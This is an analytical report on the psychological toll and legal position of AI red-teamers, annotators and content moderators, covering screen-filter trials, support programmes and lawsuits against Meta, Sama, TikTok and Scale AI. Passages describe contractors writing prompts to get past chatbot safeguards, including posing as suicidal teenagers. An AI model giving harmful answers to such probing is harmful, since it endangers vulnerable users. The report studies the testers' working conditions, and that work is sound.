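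The work was also unevenly spread. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of about 620 each. At ten conversations an hour, each would have spent about 62 hours trying to make a chatbot behave badly. If every conversation had lasted four turns, each would have read about 5,000 answers. Long-term effects would be most likely in this group, but the paper gives no separate well-being figures for it.

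The published well-being figures come from 49 survey responses by 15 reviewers. They rated ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for upset and 0.24 for both ashamed and afraid, compared with 1.73 for attentive and 0.92 for inspired. Comments were enthusiastic, and one person wrote "I love being part of a team".

These averages suggest that most reviewers did not find the task upsetting, but one reviewer could still have been very upset. An average of 0.31 over 49 responses is a total of about 15 points. Fifteen mildly upset responses would produce that total, and so would four responses from a single very upset reviewer. The researchers sent the survey through the group chat they used for instructions, so anyone hoping for more work had a reason to sound cheerful. They did not ask about sleep or intrusive memories, and they report no assessment before the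 work began or months after it ended.

The paper also states that red-team members enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions, citing surveys and informal feedback. The detailed results cover only reviewing, so they can't establish this for the hundreds of people who wrote attacks. They also can't show which safeguards worked, because Anthropic had no comparison group without safeguards. These criticisms are possible because Anthropic published its methods, pay rates and survey results.

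### What automated red-teaming removes

One model can now write the attacks and another can grade the answers, so a whole round of testing can run without anyone writing a harmful prompt. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account by Microsoft's red team, says that the company's PyRIT software generates prompts, runs attacks and scores the responses. Automated methods now apply to the routine parts of red-teaming, although some of the workers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed in 2023 had believed that such methods didn't apply to this work.

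How much automation reduces people's exposure to harmful content depends on what they still check. In an invented example, a team runs 10,000 attacks and 500 succeed. A grading model flags 600 answers as harmful, including 450 of the 500 harmful ones.

| Arrangement | Attacks people write | Answers people read | Harmful answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
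| Models attack and grade, people check every flagged answer | 0 | 600 | 450 |
| Models attack and grade, people check the 50 most serious | 0 | 50 | 50 |

In the second row, people read 94% fewer answers but only 10% fewer harmful ones. They no longer have to role-play, and their remaining work resembles moderating a queue with a very high concentration of harmful content. In the third row, people read 90% fewer harmful answers, but those still doing the work see only the worst material. Automated attacks are also easy to repeat. If the team ran ten times as many and still checked every flagged answer, people would read 4,500 harmful answers, nine times as many as when they did everything themselves.

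Sparing people from writing attack prompts matters more as models become harder to attack. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a Scale AI test with 1,849 prompts. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, broke the rules on 44% of the prompts, and the two best closed models on under 1%. A person writing similar prompts by hand would need two or three for each violation by the open-weight model, but more than 100 for each violation by the best closed ones. Skilled attackers who adapt to the answers would need fewer, but they would still write far more harmful text than they got back.

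Using prompts written by someone else may also reduce guilt. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that a prepared list was reassuring because of the thought "I didn't come up with this". A single interview is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that writing the prompts is part of what makes the job hard. Laboratories can also reuse old attacks, which spares people some writing without requiring an attacking model. Anthropic published its 2022 collection except for a part it filtered out, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a 2026 interview study of 22 practitioners, includes both people who create such datasets and people who reuse them.

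An old dataset or a grading model can only detect harms that somebody has already described. Microsoft's team leaves it to people to decide which risks matter most, design attacks on whole systems and define new categories of harm. It also wants testers to ask whether an answer makes them uncomfortable. A team that relies on this discomfort to identify harm can't shield its testers completely. Scale AI likewise relies on human judgment when it has cybersecurity experts assess whether software that a model builds during a test is dangerous.

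People also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. When Anthropic's three reviewers and the original attacker made yes-or-no judgements on the same conversations, their agreement was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A grading model would be more consistent, but people would still have to decide which human judgements it should follow. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) says the field as a whole has no standard definition of success, and argues that software should support human judgement rather than replace it.

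Gillespie and colleagues worry that automation will make the remaining workers less visible and draw money away from their care. They offer no data, but the concern is reasonable. A company that describes its testing as automated has less reason to budget for counselling, even if a few people still confirm every serious finding.

### Staff, contractors and volunteers

No major laboratory appears to publish how many people do its red-teaming or how the hours are split between employees and outsiders. Accounts from 2025 and 2026 suggest that in-house teams generally set priorities and build tools, while contractors and freelancers do much of the repetitive prompting. Outside specialists advise on particular dangers, and OpenAI brought in more than 50 before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies sometimes reward such experts with reputation or free use of a model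 instead of money.

Employees usually have the most secure jobs, although they may find it hard to refuse a request. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China. Of the 15 whose workplaces they report, six worked inside technology companies, five at universities, two at independent testing firms and two on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers found participants through social networks and referrals, so these numbers don't describe the industry as a whole, but they show that inexperienced people do some of the work.

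Meta's use of contractors is unusually well documented because journalists obtained internal material. In April 2026, WIRED's *‘It’s Undignified’* reported that the outsourcing firm Covalen might cut more than 700 jobs, about 500 of them held by annotators who checked the output of Meta's AI models and sometimes wrote elaborate prompts to get past a model's safeguards. One said they had spent "days on end pretending to be suicidal". The Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online* quoted another former Covalen annotator, who said trainers had to "think like a predator". Like the moderators whose decisions trained Meta's AI, some of these workers believed they were training their own replacement.

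On a separate Covalen project, hundreds of contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED, says a single round in 2025 involved more than 45,000 prompts and the project was still active in April 2026. One spreadsheet held 3,748 prompts, including hundreds about suicide and self-harm and hundreds about eating disorders. Many were written as if by a child in crisis. The contractors copied the replies into spreadsheets, so Meta was still using people to do this work in bulk while it rapidly automated its moderation.

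Some of the contractors feared they might be creating or storing illegal abuse material. Two lawyers who looked at examples for WIRED said the material was not illegal, but the contractors did not have that reassurance while they worked. Meta called the testing responsible and standard in the industry. The companies that owned the chatbots had not authorised it.

Freelancers do similar work through Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. The company promises them warnings and the right to stop, and says in *Scale's role in building a safer internet* that leaving a project doesn't affect their other work on the platform. Business Insider's *Docs show how freelancers test AI by creating 'harmful' prompts* (2025), based on leaked documents, reports that they could not opt out of particular risk categories once assigned. If both are true, a freelancer who can't bear to write about suicide might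 have to give up the whole project, and the income from it, to avoid that subject. Anthropic also uses workers on data platforms for adversarial testing.

Unpaid volunteers have mostly red-teamed models at public events and in informal online communities. More than 2,000 people, including novices and children, attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Such events bring in people whom companies rarely hire, but they last only a few days and depend on companies to grant access. The organisers provided therapists. Nobody used them, which the organisers took as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may need help without asking for it, especially if they are embarrassed or don't yet realise that something has affected them.

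## Whether screen tools and support programmes protect reviewers

An employer whose reviewers still have to look at harmful material can change how it appears on screen, train reviewers to cope with it, or cut the hours each reviewer spends on it. Screen tools are the easiest to test, because researchers can recruit people online and show them the same material with and without the tool.

### Blurred and grey images

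Meta lets its reviewers blur images or turn them grey. Blurring hides wounds, weapons and faces, while turning images grey removes colour, which tends to hold attention and raise emotional arousal, especially when it is red. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) reports that Facebook's tools could also mute the sound, and that reviewers could sometimes decide from the text of a post without looking at the picture. With an AI-written summary, the reviewer would read a description first and open the image only if the description wasn't enough to decide. None of the blurring trials tested such summaries.

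Karunakaran and Ramakrishan's *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* reports the first trial, held at Google in 2019 with professional moderators working on live queues. After two weeks with ordinary images, 76 moderators spent two weeks with grey images and 37 with blurred ones. Positive feelings increased with the grey images and decreased with the blurred ones, which irritated the moderators. Neither filter changed negative feelings. No group kept the ordinary images throughout, so the improvement with grey images could have come from an easier two weeks or from expecting the filter to help.

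Das and colleagues then compared six versions of the screen. Each crowdworker sorted nine images, six of them sexual or violent. Compared with clear images, accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower with a medium blur that workers couldn't remove, and 27 points lower with a strong one. Workers who could uncover parts of a blurred image by clicking or hovering were about as accurate as those with clear images. Those who could adjust the blur with a slider also felt more positive afterwards than those with clear images. These results suggest that reviewers should control the blur themselves, although each worker sorted only six sexual or violent images.

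In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026), Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and other psychologists at Flinders University in Australia randomly assigned 309 online participants to see clear, grey or blurred versions of the same 32 images, 24 of them disturbing. Participants decided whether each image broke Facebook's rules. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind.

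Mood worsened and anxiety rose by about the same amount in all three groups. The group shown blurred images reported 42% more intrusive memories than the group shown clear ones, though chance could explain the difference. People shown blurred images said they tried hard to imagine the missing details, which might cancel out any benefit of hiding them. The experiment was large enough to detect a small-to-medium effect, but it could have missed a smaller benefit.

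In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Seventy per cent chose clear images, about half of them because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose a filter believed it had softened the images, but their mood, anxiety and number of intrusive memories were no better. They also found the memories more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people had chosen the filters. An employer therefore can't find out whether a tool protects reviewers by asking whether they like it.

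Participants in every group correctly identified about 13.5 of 14 clear violations. That was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had picked images on which nearly everyone agreed and excluded anyone who got more than three wrong. Das and colleagues' results are a better guide to how a fixed blur affects accuracy. Participants in the Flinders experiments also couldn't adjust each image separately, so the results don't rule out a benefit from that control.

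### Softened text

Blurring doesn't help with hate speech, because the harm lies in the meaning. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that covers the name of the group under attack and replaces insults with milder wording. Reviewers can click to see the original. This is meant to give them a moment to prepare and let them skip the original when they don't need it.

The researchers asked 80 people in South Korea, 11 of whom had moderated online communities, to judge 100 news comments, half of them hateful. They divided them into four groups of 20:

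| What participants saw | Mood afterwards (−24 to 24) | Fatigue afterwards (higher is worse) | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 1.95 | 9.05 | 79% | 62% | 18.1 minutes |
| Target hidden | 2.70 | 6.20 | 75% | 54% | 18.1 minutes |
| Insults softened | 0.20 | 8.35 | 80% | 67% | 26.1 minutes |
| Both, with originals a click away | −0.30 | 10.50 | 79% | 71% | 25.2 minutes |

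Only the differences in time were statistically significant. Every group started with a mood score between 10 and 12, so the task made all of them feel much worse. The paper's summary mentions a slight increase in the share of hateful comments caught, but this could easily be due to chance.

Participants nevertheless rated the altered comments as less hateful, and three quarters of those who saw only softened insults said the softening had protected them. Park and colleagues suggest that people lost the benefit by spending longer on each comment and trying to guess the original. With 20 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large effects. Hiding the target deserves a larger trial because participants who saw those comments had the best mood and fatigue scores and took no extra time. It might help most when the reviewer belongs to the group under attack. But participants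 were also least accurate when the target was hidden, and some comments are hateful only because of whom they describe.

Softening the insults made the work take about 40% longer, so an employer would need about 40% more paid hours for the same queue. A live system would probably perform worse than the experimental one, because in the experiment people had already marked the insults and two of the researchers picked the best of GPT-4o's paraphrases. Without that help, software might miss a coded insult or soften it until the comment looked harmless.

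### Imaginary bulletproof glass

Some guides for journalists recommend imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. The advice has some basis in theory, because other ways of creating psychological distance, such as picturing a scene moving away, reduce emotional reactions. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence of protection*, tested it on 202 online participants with a similar set of 32 images. They asked 100 of the participants to imagine the glass and reminded this group three times during the task.

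Imagining the glass made no difference to mood or anxiety. People who imagined it had an average of 9.4 intrusive memories in five minutes, compared with 9.9 in the other group. But they rated these memories as less vivid (4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.6), less unwanted and less intrusive, so the paper's title is a little too strong.

But only people who had intrusive memories could rate them. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the paper's tests, that was 80 of the 100 people in the glass group and 68 of the 102 in the other. If the additional people in the glass group had only faint memories, they would have lowered the average even if the glass softened nobody's memories. Participants who thought the glass had helped also became more anxious during the task than those who didn't. McDonough and colleagues conclude that nobody should recommend the technique to moderators. That seems right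 because, although the technique is free, it could give people false confidence.

### Half an hour and several years

Moderators may judge 700 to 2,000 items a day. At that rate, the 32 images in the Flinders experiments would take up 8 to 22 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Participants had no quota, watched no videos and saw no child abuse, and only about 6% of those in the image-filter experiments had any moderation experience. Memories that return within five minutes are a reasonable warning sign, but PTSD symptoms last for more than a month.

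Long exposure can also make some moderators numb and others more sensitive. In one earlier experiment, experienced moderators became more stressed when researchers showed them cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks. A tool that helps newcomers might therefore do nothing for experienced moderators, or even make things worse.

Lewitzka and colleagues argue that a filter that fails with fairly mild material and no time pressure is unlikely to work under harsher conditions. Their argument is convincing for a reviewer's mood at the end of a task but less so for illness, because a benefit too small to detect after 32 images could add up over a year. Optional blurring is still worth offering, since it costs little and reviewers can turn it off, but employers have no good grounds for counting it as protection when they decide how long someone can safely work on a graphic queue.

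### A resilience programme and its missing comparison

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) is the longest study. It follows moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, who attended regular sessions during paid working time. The sessions covered skills such as calming the nervous system and managing negative self-talk, and attendance was 80% to 90%. Secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly.

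The study had no control group, so it can't show what would have happened without the programme. All the authors worked for TaskUs, which employed the moderators and ran the sessions. The researchers were separate from the team that delivered the programme, and they promised confidentiality, but some moderators may still have hesitated to tell their employer's researchers that they were unwell.

The sample also shrank from 311 people to 131, and Savio and colleagues couldn't establish why. People may have left the company, stopped answering or joined too late for a third survey. Among the 131 who completed all three surveys, average secondary traumatic stress rose from 20.2 near the start to 21.2 at the end, on a scale from 10 to 50, though that rise could be chance. The other 180 had started at about 21.8, so the people missing at the end had been somewhat worse off from the beginning. Because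 the first overall average includes them and the last doesn't, stress looks flat across the whole sample, at 21.1 near the start and 21.2 at the end.

The surveys ran for 18 months, but the 131 moderators' first and last answers were only about 11 months apart on average. They took the first survey about two months into the job, so it missed any harm from the first weeks.

TaskUs also screens applicants with a psychological test. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* (2026) finds that results on this test predict later burnout and secondary traumatic stress. The moderators' fairly good scores may therefore partly reflect whom the company hired. Screening may reduce how many people become ill, but it doesn't make the work safer for those hired.

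Savio and colleagues argue that withholding the programme from a control group would have been unethical. This assumes the programme works, which a trial would test. The company could have introduced it at different sites in a random order, or compared two versions of it, as they suggest for future research.

Individual counselling has even less evidence, since none of these studies compared moderators who received it with others who didn't. Access can also be poor. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) describes a site in Austin, Texas, where five counsellors supported 450 moderators. If each counsellor held 20 sessions a week, a moderator would get one about every four and a half weeks. The paper also mentions reports that employers had pressed counsellors to reveal what moderators said in sessions, which would discourage moderators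 from speaking honestly.

### Hours, rotation and quotas

None of these experiments changed anyone's hours, queue, quota or manager. The case for such changes rests mainly on surveys, which found worse health among moderators exposed to harmful content daily, and a weaker link between health and workplace culture. The reasoning for these changes is more direct than for a filter or a coping exercise, because they reduce what a person sees or the pressure they are under when they see it.

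Rotation spreads the worst material among more people. Suppose five reviewers share a graphic queue, but one works on it every day and the others hardly ever see it. Based on the average distress scores in Spence and DeMarco's survey, that person would score 16.9 and the others 12.3 each, for an overall average of 13.2. If each reviewer took one day a week instead, all five might score about 12.7. Rotation would barely change the average, but it would help the worst-affected person considerably. This calculation assumes that exposure caused the differences in the survey and that a full day a week is no worse than the "weekly or monthly" exposure the survey recorded.

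Zevo Health, which sells wellbeing services for moderators, gives advice that conflicts with rotating reviewers between types of content. It recommends keeping them on queues of similar content so that the material startles them less, while also cutting their time on the worst of it, but it offers no trial to support this. Reviewers who rotate also have to learn more rules, which may make them less accurate. An employer could avoid some of these problems by rotating people weekly rather than several times a day.

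The cost of breaks is easier to estimate. Park and colleagues cite a standard recommendation of seven and a half minutes after every 50 minutes of review, which takes up 13% of working time, or about an hour in an eight-hour shift. Unless employers lowered quotas to match, reviewers would work faster between breaks. Stefania Pifer, a psychologist who advises technology companies, told a journalist that companies "might provide Zumba and yoga" without considering the harm done by rigid targets or by not letting people leave their desks. Looser quotas reduce output, but they might improve accuracy by giving reviewers time to think. A company could test this by relaxing the quota for randomly chosen teams and comparing their health and error rates with those of other teams.

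Limiting each reviewer's hours on severe material may cost less than it seems. A queue with 60 hours of severe material a day needs ten reviewers at six hours each, or 20 at three hours each. The second arrangement costs the employer little extra if the 20 reviewers have other useful work for the rest of the day. AI often takes over the milder queues, which makes such work harder to find. If the reviewers have nothing else to do, paying them for a full day doubles the wage cost of the queue, while paying them for only three hours cuts their income by more than half.

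## Who pays for injury, lost jobs and machine mistakes

A reviewer who becomes ill despite screen tools, counselling and breaks may need long treatment and be unable to work. The reviewer bears the cost of treatment and the lost wages unless an insurer covers them, or a court order or settlement makes someone else pay.

### Facebook's settlement in the United States

The best-known payment to moderators came from *Scola v. Facebook*. Selena Scola, who had moderated for Facebook through a staffing firm, sued in California in 2018, arguing that the company had failed to protect moderators from psychological injury. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered about 11,250 people who had worked for Facebook's contractors in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida since 2015.

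Each moderator was due at least $1,000, whether or not they were ill. One diagnosed condition added $1,500, several could bring up to $6,000, and those who documented further harm could claim damages of up to $50,000. Before lawyers' fees, the fund averaged about $4,600 a person and could have paid the $50,000 maximum to only 1,040 people. A moderator without a diagnosis could count on only the $1,000, enough for six therapy sessions at $150 each.

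Facebook also promised better counselling and tools that mute videos or show them in black and white. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Facebook was responsible for its contractors' staff. Moderators in other states and countries got nothing from the settlement, and neither did annotators.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta and Sama

Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. A larger group of moderators sued in March 2023. By then Meta had decided to close the moderation hub that Sama ran for it, eliminating more than 200 jobs and leaving many foreign staff without work permits, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws. The group alleged unfair dismissal and said Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. They also said that they were paid less than moderators in Europe and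 the United States and that their medical cover didn't include dedicated psychiatrists, according to The Standard's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it wasn't registered in Kenya. The labour court rejected this argument in Motaung's case in February 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases in September 2024 (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre). These rulings allow the cases to go ahead but don't establish that Meta did anything wrong.

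The moderators won their biggest success in June 2023, when Justice Byram Ongaya held that Meta was their "true employer". *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), by Foxglove, a British legal campaign group that supports the moderators, describes the ruling as probably the first of its kind in the world. The Kenyan newspaper Nation reported that the judge also put the redundancies on hold until the case was decided and ordered proper psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling". But the ruling was provisional. Settlement talks with Meta collapsed that October, according to MyJoyOnline, and in December a judge declined to hold Meta in contempt over unpaid wages.

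Progress since then has been slow. A judge refused to suspend the group's case while Meta tried to take the question of jurisdiction to the Supreme Court (Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*). Rulings in both cases were due on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them (allAfrica). In April the court ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify (Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026)). The dispute was still open when Ngugi wrote about it in November. Well over a hundred of the claimants have a psychiatrist's diagnosis, but no court has yet decided whether Meta owes them compensation.

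Reports disagree about how much the group is claiming. An Associated Press story reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre gives $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million for each of about 185 people. Mwananchi gives 25.9 billion shillings, which is about $200 million, or a little over $1 million each. The lower figure looks more plausible because it is close, per person, to the claim of thirty other former moderators, who want 3.6 billion shillings, or about $930,000 each. The higher figure may come from confusion with a separate Kenyan suit against Meta, over hate speech in Ethiopia, which has also been reported as a $1.6 billion claim.

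Sama's liquidation makes the "true employer" question more urgent. If the court finds that Sama alone employed the moderators, they may win a judgment that Sama has little money left to pay. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has in effect taken Meta's side. A bill proposed in 2024 would have made outsourcing firms, rather than their foreign clients, liable for workers' claims.

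### A work injury in Spain

In January 2024 a labour court in Barcelona ruled that a moderator's mental illness was a work injury. He had reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts for a local subsidiary of Telus, the Canadian outsourcing firm. The authorities had treated his sick leave as ordinary illness, but the judge found that the job was the only trigger.

The ruling changed how Spain's social insurance system treated his illness. For an ordinary illness, workers generally receive nothing for three days, 60% of their reference wage until day 20 and 75% after that. For a work injury, they receive 75% from the day after they stop working. Over the first 20 days, the difference is about five days' pay. Being classed as a work injury matters more if the illness becomes a permanent disability, because it can raise the pension. It also helps the worker claim damages from the employer, and if the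 employer broke safety rules, the authorities can make it pay an extra 30% to 50% on top of the benefits.

This is the most practical of these routes for someone who needs income now. The worker doesn't have to show that Meta was the employer or that anyone was negligent. But the insurance system pays first, so Meta may pay nothing for an illness that its content caused. Each worker also has to show that their illness came from the job, and freelancers and people in countries without such insurance can't use this route.

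### Annotators' suits in the United States

American annotators have begun to bring similar claims. In *Schuster v. Scale AI*, filed in federal court in California in January 2025, contractors allege that Scale AI had them work on prompts about violence and child abuse without adequate psychological protection, and misled them about the job. Scale AI has said it warns workers and lets them stop.

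A suit filed against Surge AI in California in May 2025 is mainly about wages. It alleges that the company misclassified annotators on its DataAnnotation platform as independent contractors and did not pay them for some of their time, including training. If the workers win, they could receive back pay, but the ruling would not establish that harmful content had made anyone ill. No American court appears to have ruled on whether annotation caused a worker's illness. Surge AI also uses annotators abroad, whom the suit does little to help.

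### Proving who the employer is

A moderator's contract usually names the outsourcing firm as the employer, but the platform writes the rules, supplies the software and decides how much work there is. Courts that look mainly at the contract will hold the outsourcing firm responsible, while those that look at control may hold the platform responsible. A Kenyan judge looked at control, relying partly on the moderators' use of Facebook's own software, according to Conflict of Laws.

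A platform can see each moderation decision as the worker makes it and can measure every minute of the shift. This makes it harder for platforms to argue that they set specifications as every large customer does, and that buying a service doesn't make them employers. That argument is fair for a company that orders 10,000 translated pages and checks the result.

Moderators in the United States have another reason to sue the platform. Workers' compensation laws generally stop employees from suing their own employer for negligence, and some states restrict claims for psychological injury without a physical one. A moderator who sues the platform has to show that it had a duty to protect them even though it was not their formal employer.

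For annotators, the dispute is over whether they are employees. Under California's main test, a worker counts as an employee for most wage claims unless the company proves three things: that it doesn't control the work, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. A company that sells labelled data will have trouble proving the second. But many gig contracts send disputes to private arbitration, which can prevent workers from suing as a group.

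A recent Kenyan ruling may help some workers before they need to sue. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that it gave outsourced staff the right to join unions and benefit from workplace agreements. A union could then negotiate medical cover without first settling who the true employer is.

### Proving what caused the illness

Depression and PTSD also affect people who have never moderated content, so even a certain diagnosis doesn't prove that the job caused the illness. Civil courts in many countries ask whether it more likely than not did. Suppose 10 of every 100 comparable workers in other jobs develop depression, compared with 15 of every 100 moderators. Moderation then caused five of the 15 cases, but the chance that it caused any particular case is only one in three, so a court relying on these statistics alone would reject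 all 15 claims.

If 25 of every 100 moderators became ill, and ten of them would have been ill anyway, the chance that the work caused a given moderator's illness would be 15 in 25, or 60%. All 25 could then win their claims, including those ten. A rule based on probability can therefore pay too few people when the chance is below 50% and too many when it is above. Nobody knows the chance for moderators well enough to say which would happen.

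Evidence about an individual moderator can strengthen or weaken the claim that work caused their illness. Someone with no psychiatric history who has flashbacks of a particular video from work has a much stronger case than someone with low mood and a recent divorce. This is why PTSD is easier to link to the job than depression. But the best record of what a moderator watched is on the platform's servers, and few moderators had a psychological assessment before their first shift. Employers could provide these assessments, though they could also use them to reject applicants or to blame an illness on earlier problems.

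For its smaller payments, the American settlement avoided this problem by accepting a diagnosis. This is less precise than a trial but much faster, which matters to someone who can't wait four years for treatment.

### TikTok's London redundancies

In June 2025 TikTok announced that it would add more than 500 jobs in Britain. Internal documents from May set out plans to continue human moderation in London until at least the end of the year, according to Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*. But on 22 August TikTok told its London trust and safety staff that it planned to cut jobs, putting 439 at risk. Workers had been due to vote on union recognition on 29 August, The Independent reported.

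Britain's Trades Union Congress and online safety campaigners wrote to Parliament's technology committee on 13 October, according to TUC (2025). A week later Alistair Law, a TikTok policy director, told the committee that most of those potentially affected were "not in front line moderation roles", according to The Independent's *TikTok urged to clarify how it will moderate content*. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, then asked TikTok whether it had assessed the risk to users and whether outside firms would take over the work. Law replied on 7 November that the company's analysis showed a safety benefit. The committee complained that he had not shared the data or the risk assessment, Nation.Cymru reported.

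Law told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in March 2026 that TikTok had completed the cuts at the end of 2025 and had given some of its test data to Ofcom, the British regulator (*Oral evidence*, 2026). MPs asked about reports that TikTok had already made staff redundant while it was still calling the redundancies proposals. Law denied this, but said that some staff had signed settlements while others were still being consulted.

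Two moderators began legal action in December 2025. They want an employment tribunal to declare the dismissals unlawful, give them their jobs back and compensate them for lost pay. TikTok told Sky News that the claim was "baseless" and that the cuts were part of a global reorganisation.

Four quality analysts brought a second case weeks later. Their main job had been to check the work of TikTok's outsourced moderators overseas. In September 2025 TikTok told them to apply for nearly identical jobs in a new "AI Data Operations" team. Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months* alleges that TikTok rejected every union member who applied and gave the jobs only to non-members. The dismissed workers were still fighting TikTok when Elton reported on the dispute in November 2026.

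The timing and the May documents support the workers' claim that the union vote influenced the decision. TikTok's best evidence is that it cut similar teams in Germany, the Netherlands and Asia, where the London vote could not have been the reason. Both sides could be partly right, since a company might plan global cuts for business reasons and still bring the London announcement forward to avoid a vote. The second case may be easier to test, because a tribunal can compare the applicants TikTok accepted with those it rejected.

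The cases may do little for the staff who settled, because British settlement agreements normally require employees to give up specified claims in return for money. TikTok has faced no comparable claim in London for psychological injury, and workers who win these cases would be compensated for losing their jobs, but not for any harm from what they had watched.

### How much of the London work went to AI

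The clearest example of work moving to AI is the data-labelling team that Quinn described, which held about a third of the 439 affected jobs (roughly 146). Law told MPs that "technical development" had overtaken some of this labelling. That can't account for all of the team's affected jobs, because he said "some" and the team had other duties.

The other 290 or so jobs are harder to trace. TikTok told AFP that the work would move to other European offices and some outside providers, according to SpaceDaily. Agency workers abroad would replace some of the London staff, Carroll reported (*TikTok accused of 'backtracking' on safety commitments*, 2025). The union called the redundancies a "sham" to cover offshoring (Sky News, *'We wouldn't let our children on the app'*). In their letter, the campaigners named Kenya and the Philippines as examples of where the work might go, but gave no numbers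 (TUC, *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*).

TikTok has not published how it divided the hours between AI, its own offices and agencies. Based on the public evidence, AI may have replaced up to a third of the jobs more or less directly, and an unknown share of the rest moved to other people. TikTok had already told British staff in 2024 that it would work more closely with outside partners, many of them in countries with much lower wages, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ).

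How the work is divided between AI and people elsewhere matters because only AI removes exposure. If London moderators stop watching 1,000 hours of graphic video and AI takes 400 of them, people elsewhere still watch 600, possibly for less money and with less access to treatment. Some of the work may have moved twice. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, an article for the French site Mediapart, that TikTok announced 667 job cuts in Ireland in July 2026, mostly in trust and safety. The cuts amount to 40% of its workforce there. A union said the threatened staff included specialists in child abuse, extremism and self-harm.

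Law gave MPs one figure on exposure, saying that the graphic violent or sexual content passed to TikTok's human moderators had fallen by 76%. That would be a very large benefit. If TikTok kept about 64% of its moderators, as its European figures suggest, each would see on average 62% less than before (0.24/0.64 = 0.375). Each would see more than before only if TikTok cut more than 76% of its moderators.

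But Law gave no starting date and didn't say whether "human moderators" included agency staff. If the figure includes them, AI or a fall in graphic uploads must have caused the drop. If it covers only TikTok's own employees, agency staff in Nairobi or Manila may now be viewing some of the missing 76%. TikTok could settle this by giving the same figure for every agency that reviews its videos.

### Job losses at Meta's contractors

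Relocation also explains some of the job losses at Meta's contractors. More than 2,000 people in Barcelona faced redundancy in 2025 after Meta ended its contract with Telus. Meta said it had moved the work to other sites, so the cuts do not show that it needed 2,000 fewer reviewers. When Sama stopped moderating for Meta in 2023, Majorel took over the contract. Majorel's moderators in Ghana later reported depression and anxiety similar to those Sama's moderators in Nairobi had described.

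More recently, annotators' jobs have also been at risk, including about 500 at Covalen in Ireland. In Nairobi, Sama lost a Meta contract it had tried to keep, which led to 1,108 redundancy notices, Capital FM reported. These were probably annotation jobs, because Sama had already stopped doing moderation.

Sama issued the notices under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which sets a minimum of 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. On Sama's lowest salary in 2025, that is about 15,400 shillings ($119) for each year, or about $357 for someone with three years' service. The British minimum is also low. A 30-year-old Londoner with three years' service and a salary of £25,000 is entitled to three weeks' pay, or about £1,440, although employers often pay more.

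Neither minimum includes treatment. At Sama, private health insurance ended with the contract. A dismissed moderator in London can use the National Health Service, and one in Barcelona can use Spain's public system, so taxpayers bear part of the cost. The psychiatric care that the Kenyan judge ordered in 2023 is the closest these disputes have come to continuing support, but the ruling was provisional. No contractor appears to have promised dismissed moderators psychological care for as long as their symptoms last. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers in Kenya are still seeking accountability for their conditions.

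Workers who organise to get such support risk losing their jobs. Staff at Telus in Turkey are suing over dismissals that followed union activity, according to TBIJ (2025). Telus said it had followed a structured process and that the union was not eligible to represent its workers. A union official replied that a company can block bargaining simply by contesting the union's status in court.

### Users who lose accounts and users who get hurt

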